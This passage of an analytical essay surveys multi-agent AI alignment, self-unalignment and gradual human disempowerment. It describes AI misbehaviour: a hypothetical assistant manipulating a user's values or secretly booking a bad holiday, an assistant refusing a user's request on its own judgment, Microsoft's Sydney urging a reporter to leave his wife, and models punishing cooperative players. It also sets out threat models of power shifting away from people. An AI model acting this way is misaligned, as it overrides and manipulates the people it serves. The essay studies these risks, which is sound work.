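Structure can also make groups more competent. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds stating one or two important facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On 18 puzzles, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, although nobody told the agents that they had different information. This doesn't make a group cleverer than one agent with all the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that claims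 of collective intelligence need strong single-agent comparisons with the same computing budget.

### Good wholes from bad parts

A group can be aligned even when its members aren't. Suppose the restaurants charge anyone who holds several tables 2 points. If Bob's assistant books one table, Ann's now gets her 3 points by booking one and 2 by holding several. If Bob's holds several, Ann's gets her 0 by booking one and −1 by holding several. Both assistants therefore book one table, and Ann and Bob get 3 points each. The charge changes which choice is best for each assistant's own user, without making either assistant care about the other's user.

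This requires someone with the power to charge. Otherwise, the players would have to punish one another, which works well among people. In experiments with the public goods game, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the last round if they could pay to punish others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some models punished the players who had contributed most, starting in the first round, before anyone had a record of selfishness. A rule that makes people cooperate may therefore fail with AI agents if it relies on them to enforce it sensibly.

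Training may help where the rule alone doesn't. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* replaced ordinary reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. The resulting agents still maximised their own reward, but they kept the players' total welfare up by punishing greedy players. Of these experiments, this one perhaps comes closest to an aligned group of selfish agents, if "aligned" means good for all the players together.

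Shen and colleagues tested the effect of bad members more directly. They sampled 90 consultancies with different structures, each made of 3 to 16 agents, and told some of the agents to ignore ethics. Consultancies with more normally instructed agents made proposals that were more ethical but achieved less for the business. A consultancy's structure had little effect, so it didn't make up for bad members.

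A group can sometimes become more competent when one of its agents isn't trying to find the right answer. Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to argue against the others. With GPT-4.1, this raised the group's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, probably because the others no longer agreed so quickly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. These figures seem to depend heavily on the choice of puzzles, since groups using Gemini 2.5 Flash were right only 17.3% of the time on the larger set of 18 puzzles.

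Conformity could also help keep a group aligned, because De Marzo and colleagues' equation doesn't depend on which opinion is the good one. If agents lean towards a harmful opinion, but not too strongly, a group that starts with a large majority for the harmless one should keep that majority. It would be about as vulnerable to a few stubborn agents as any other group in that position.

Faults can also cancel out, as when Cash refused Claudius's requests for leniency in the lunchroom shop. A designer who wants one agent's faults to offset another's has to know what the faults are and choose agents that don't share them.

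## Would the whole serve the people in it?

A team can settle every disagreement among its members and still harm the people it affects. A tobacco company may have loyal staff, sound accounts and one clear goal, and still sell a product that kills many of its customers. In South Africa under apartheid, ministries, courts and police cooperated for decades to keep most of the population from voting. Both the company and the state easily pass Dennett's test for agency, because their goals predict much of what they do.

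### One firm, four verdicts

*A phylogeny of agents* describes how different experts might judge the same automated AI firm. An economist sees a firm that follows regulations, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist sees one that carries out its stated utility function flawlessly. Someone who studies cooperation between AI systems may find that it is driving its rivals into a race that leaves everyone worse off. A biologist may compare it to a field planted with a single crop, which does well until the first bad shock. The essay concludes that people who use only one of these descriptions may solve the wrong problem and create risks they can't see.

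These four verdicts conflict less than they seem to, and can all be right, because the experts are concerned with different things. The economist is talking about the shareholders' interests, the decision theorist about those of whoever wrote the utility function, and the cooperation researcher about the public's. The biologist is concerned with whether the firm will last, which matters for alignment only if somebody wants it to. The choice of description still affects what people do about the problem. Someone who sees the firm as a market will probably try to change prices, for example with a tax, while someone who sees it as a single maximiser will try to rewrite its goal.

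Naming the party doesn't settle everything, though, because a party can want incompatible things.

### Wanting two things at once

Kulveit and a co-author describe this problem in *The self-unalignment problem*, which models a person as a set of parts with different wishes, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns the wishes into actions. The parts needn't be agents, so the problem remains even if Minsky's critics are right about the mind. "What the person wants" could mean what the procedure produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better procedure would produce. Kulveit thinks that, by most definitions of alignment, either a person isn't aligned with themselves or it's unclear whether they are.

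Suppose Ann watches videos in bed from eleven until one and is tired every day. On Sunday afternoon she tells her AI assistant that she wants to stop. On Monday at eleven she asks it to open the app.

If the assistant obeys her current request, it opens the app. This policy is simple and respects her choice, but it gives no weight to what she wanted on Sunday. An assistant that learns to win approval might also find it easier to change Ann than to serve her. In Kulveit's example, someone asks an AI to help them be more productive at work. The AI could reason that they would work more if they cared less about friends, family, sports and art, and try to make them care less.

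If the assistant follows her considered wish, it refuses, and Ann may well thank it on Tuesday. But it has to judge which wish is the considered one, and it could take that judgment very far. In another of Kulveit's examples, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of their inner dialogue, concludes that they secretly want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to start the quarrel.

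The assistant could also broker a compromise between the part of Ann that wants to watch and the part that wants to sleep. The table gives made-up values for how good each amount of video is for each part.

| Minutes of video | Part that wants to watch | Part that wants to sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 6 | 8 |
| 60 | 8 | 5 |
| 120 | 10 | 0 |

Half an hour gives the highest sum and the highest product, so it looks like a fair deal. But if the app opens without a deal, the part that wants to watch already gets 10 and has no reason to accept 6. If the app stays locked, the part that wants to sleep has no reason to give way. So the assistant has a lot of power over the result by choosing the default, even if it thinks of itself as a neutral broker.

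A cleverer AI could bargain on behalf of each part, but nobody knows how the parts would fare with more computing power. Kulveit expects wishes that are easy to compute to have an advantage. For example, "eight hours of sleep" is easier to bargain for than whatever Ann gets from her videos. Under Critch's theorem, a part loses influence if it predicts badly. Kulveit also calls this "somewhat cruel", since the part may have spent its effort on working out what it values instead.

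The obvious remedy is to ask Ann in advance which arrangement she wants to be held to. For videos this is probably good enough, and people already use apps that lock them out of other apps. Kulveit objects that people's wishes about their own wishes can conflict too, so the same problem arises again. A commenter adds that arguing about values is part of being human, so an AI should leave such decisions to people where it can, and should treat doing so as a goal in itself. This is a good reason to prefer making an agreement with Ann over simulating her.

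Firms have the same problem. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a great story, and Sydney gave him one. *The self-unalignment problem* points out that part of Microsoft probably wanted attention, another part feared bad publicity, and another cared only about shareholders. Kulveit argues that one can describe almost any behaviour as aligned if nobody has specified which part counts or how to settle the conflict. He isn't claiming that Sydney was aligned.

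### Kindness to the parts

Kulveit would like a theory of composite agents to define when such an agent is kind to its parts, and which ways of changing the parts' values are fair. He observes that people differ in how they treat their own desires. Some suppress them or try to delete them, in a sort of "internal dictatorship", while he aims for an arrangement in which his desires "trust the whole". He hasn't yet turned this into a definition.

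Harsanyi's weights don't supply a definition of kindness, because a member's weight can be positive and still tiny. The welfare gap that Lee and colleagues defined comes closer, since it measures whether each member does better by its own standards. But a firm could do well on this measure by changing its employees' standards. If it persuaded every employee to want exactly what the firm wants, all the gaps would be zero and nobody would count as worse off. A definition of kindness therefore has to restrict how the whole may change its members, as well as measure how satisfied they are afterwards.

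*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more practical criterion for delegating decisions to AI. People must still be able to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but they needn't supervise every action or understand every component. By this standard, a lock on Ann's app is acceptable if she can renegotiate it every Sunday, but not if it is permanent. The criterion is incomplete, because the persuaded employees could have every right to object and never think of using it.

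### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask what AI will do to economies, cultures and states, which are some of the largest composite systems. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. They think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

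In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. So firms have to please consumers, who have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI does that work instead, the money goes elsewhere by default.

A similar change could affect governments. Suppose a government cares only about revenue, and spending 20 on schools brings in 30 in extra tax because educated workers earn more. It will fund the schools. If AI later does nine-tenths of the work and the same schools bring in only 3, the government will stop funding them, even if its ministers are as kind as before. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off resources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it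 has remained one.

Armies and ideas also depend on people, which limits the harm they can do. Soldiers may refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd, and automated forces could remove that check. A belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them, but it could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

It may be hard to stop this even if people see it coming. A firm that has people check every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. The warning may also come late. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by economists, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

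This scenario requires AI to become a better substitute for people in nearly everything, but not to seek power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such scenarios share. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, connects the scenario to ordinary use. If teams of people and AI are more efficient than people alone, their work may outcompete work by people alone even when it doesn't reflect the values of the people on the team.

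### Dependence in one direction

This is a serious problem for proposals that rely on people and AI needing each other. Suppose the two sides can produce 100 together and 20 each alone. If they split the gain from cooperation equally, which is the Nash bargaining solution in this case, each side gets 50. If AI systems could later produce 90 alone and people only 5, cooperation would add just 5, and the people's share would fall to 7.5. A coalition of the kind Ngo describes could be fair by its own rules and still leave people with very little.

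Softmax's organic alignment has the same weakness, since it also starts from interdependence. One critic warns that AIs aligned this way might come to see humans as parasites instead of useful parts of the whole. The critic sees many parallels in biology and human societies, and adds that organic alignment among people has also produced leaders like Stalin and Mao. Bodies are not a reassuring model, because they sometimes destroy healthy cells. When a tadpole becomes a frog, its body breaks down the tail and reuses the material.

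Shear holds that an AI is safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilisation and, on reflection, wants both the whole and its parts to flourish. Such an AI might look after people who were no use to it, as people look after relatives who can't do anything in return. But in that case the AI's care protects people, and dependence is only how the AI was supposed to learn to care. To test on a small scale whether the care outlasts the dependence, researchers could train agents in a game where each needs the others, change the rules so that one can no longer contribute, and see whether the rest still share with it.

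### Owners, officials and voters

Rights may protect people even when they aren't useful. Children and people too ill to work have legal rights, and pensioners can vote out a government that cuts their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these rights exist in states that still need most of their population. They expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain existing ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) likewise describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while power moves to automated processes. It would be hard to tell from the outside whether that had happened, but a reasonable test is whether an election can still reverse a decision that the automated systems favour.

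*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more economic objection. People may stop earning wages, but they will still own capital. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. Competition needn't change this, since an owner can let an AI run a business without oversight and still keep the profits. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. The essay therefore argues that power will probably end up with a small number of people. Its rough estimate is that a future in which AI is technically aligned and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

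This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is little comfort to most people. Someone who owns no shares would lose their wage and get nothing in return unless owners or governments chose to give them something. The essay accepts this and regards concentrated power as a risk.

The essay's case for the elite's safety depends on people wanting truthful advice, and it also describes how that could fail. People who give their AI systems more freedom might get ahead of their rivals, adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and choose advisers that play down the danger. More cautious people would then control a shrinking share of the economy. This seems quite plausible, since people already choose news sources that flatter them.

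The essay also argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That time is useful only if people still have the power to act once the problem is clear.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of what people might do with their free time. Citizens of ancient Athens could spend days in assemblies and on juries because enslaved people did the work. Automation could give everyone that kind of time without slavery. The paper doesn't predict that people would use it for civic life. Ann currently spends hers on videos, and the paper argues that the surrounding institutions determine how people spend their free time.

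### People as participants

Friston and colleagues give people a permanent place in their network, as "integral participants". They reject the ant colony as a model because most ants are replaceable copies of one another. Because everyone has lived a different life and knows something that nobody else does, the network has to protect individuality to work well.

People's experience is a better basis for lasting influence than their labour, because an AI can't acquire it just by working faster. But this argument still depends on people being useful. A network could value what they know without caring what happens to them, as a company can value its customers' data. Friston and colleagues recognise the danger of abuses of power. They say that technical means alone won't remove the social harms of AI, and that some combination of regulation, social policy and ethical norms will probably be necessary.

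### Aligning institutions along with AI

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. It points out that an AI that does exactly what its company wants will still cause harm if the company's goals are harmful. In its example, a social media user wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue, which can be the same whether the user found friendship or scrolled compulsively.

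They partly blame how designers represent values. A list of preferences records what people chose but not why, so Ann's late nights look like a simple wish for videos. Written principles such as "Be helpful" are too vague to settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues want *thick models of value*, which set rules for what can count as a value and record how values support one another, without dictating which values people should hold.

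In one existing method, researchers interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. They used it to ask how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her not to, citing the Bible. On reflection, they cared about things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

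Edelman and colleagues also propose a market intermediary, an AI that could bargain for thousands of customers at once and pay a company according to how much its product had improved their lives, by their own standards. In politics, they propose AI representatives that could use models of citizens' values to negotiate as fast as companies' AI systems act. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

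These ideas mainly give institutions better information about people, and do less to give people power over institutions. The intermediary has influence only because its customers have money, and the worry about gradual disempowerment is that they will have less of it. Companies could also game the new measure by lowering customers' expectations, since they would earn more when customers report better lives. Edelman and colleagues treat resistance to manipulation as an open research question and describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

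Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, and taxing AI revenue or requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind countries that don't.

Acting early should help. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to giving the public a share in AI companies, or to laws that let people challenge automated decisions. People can press for these measures most effectively while they can still strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders in ways that hurt firms and states.
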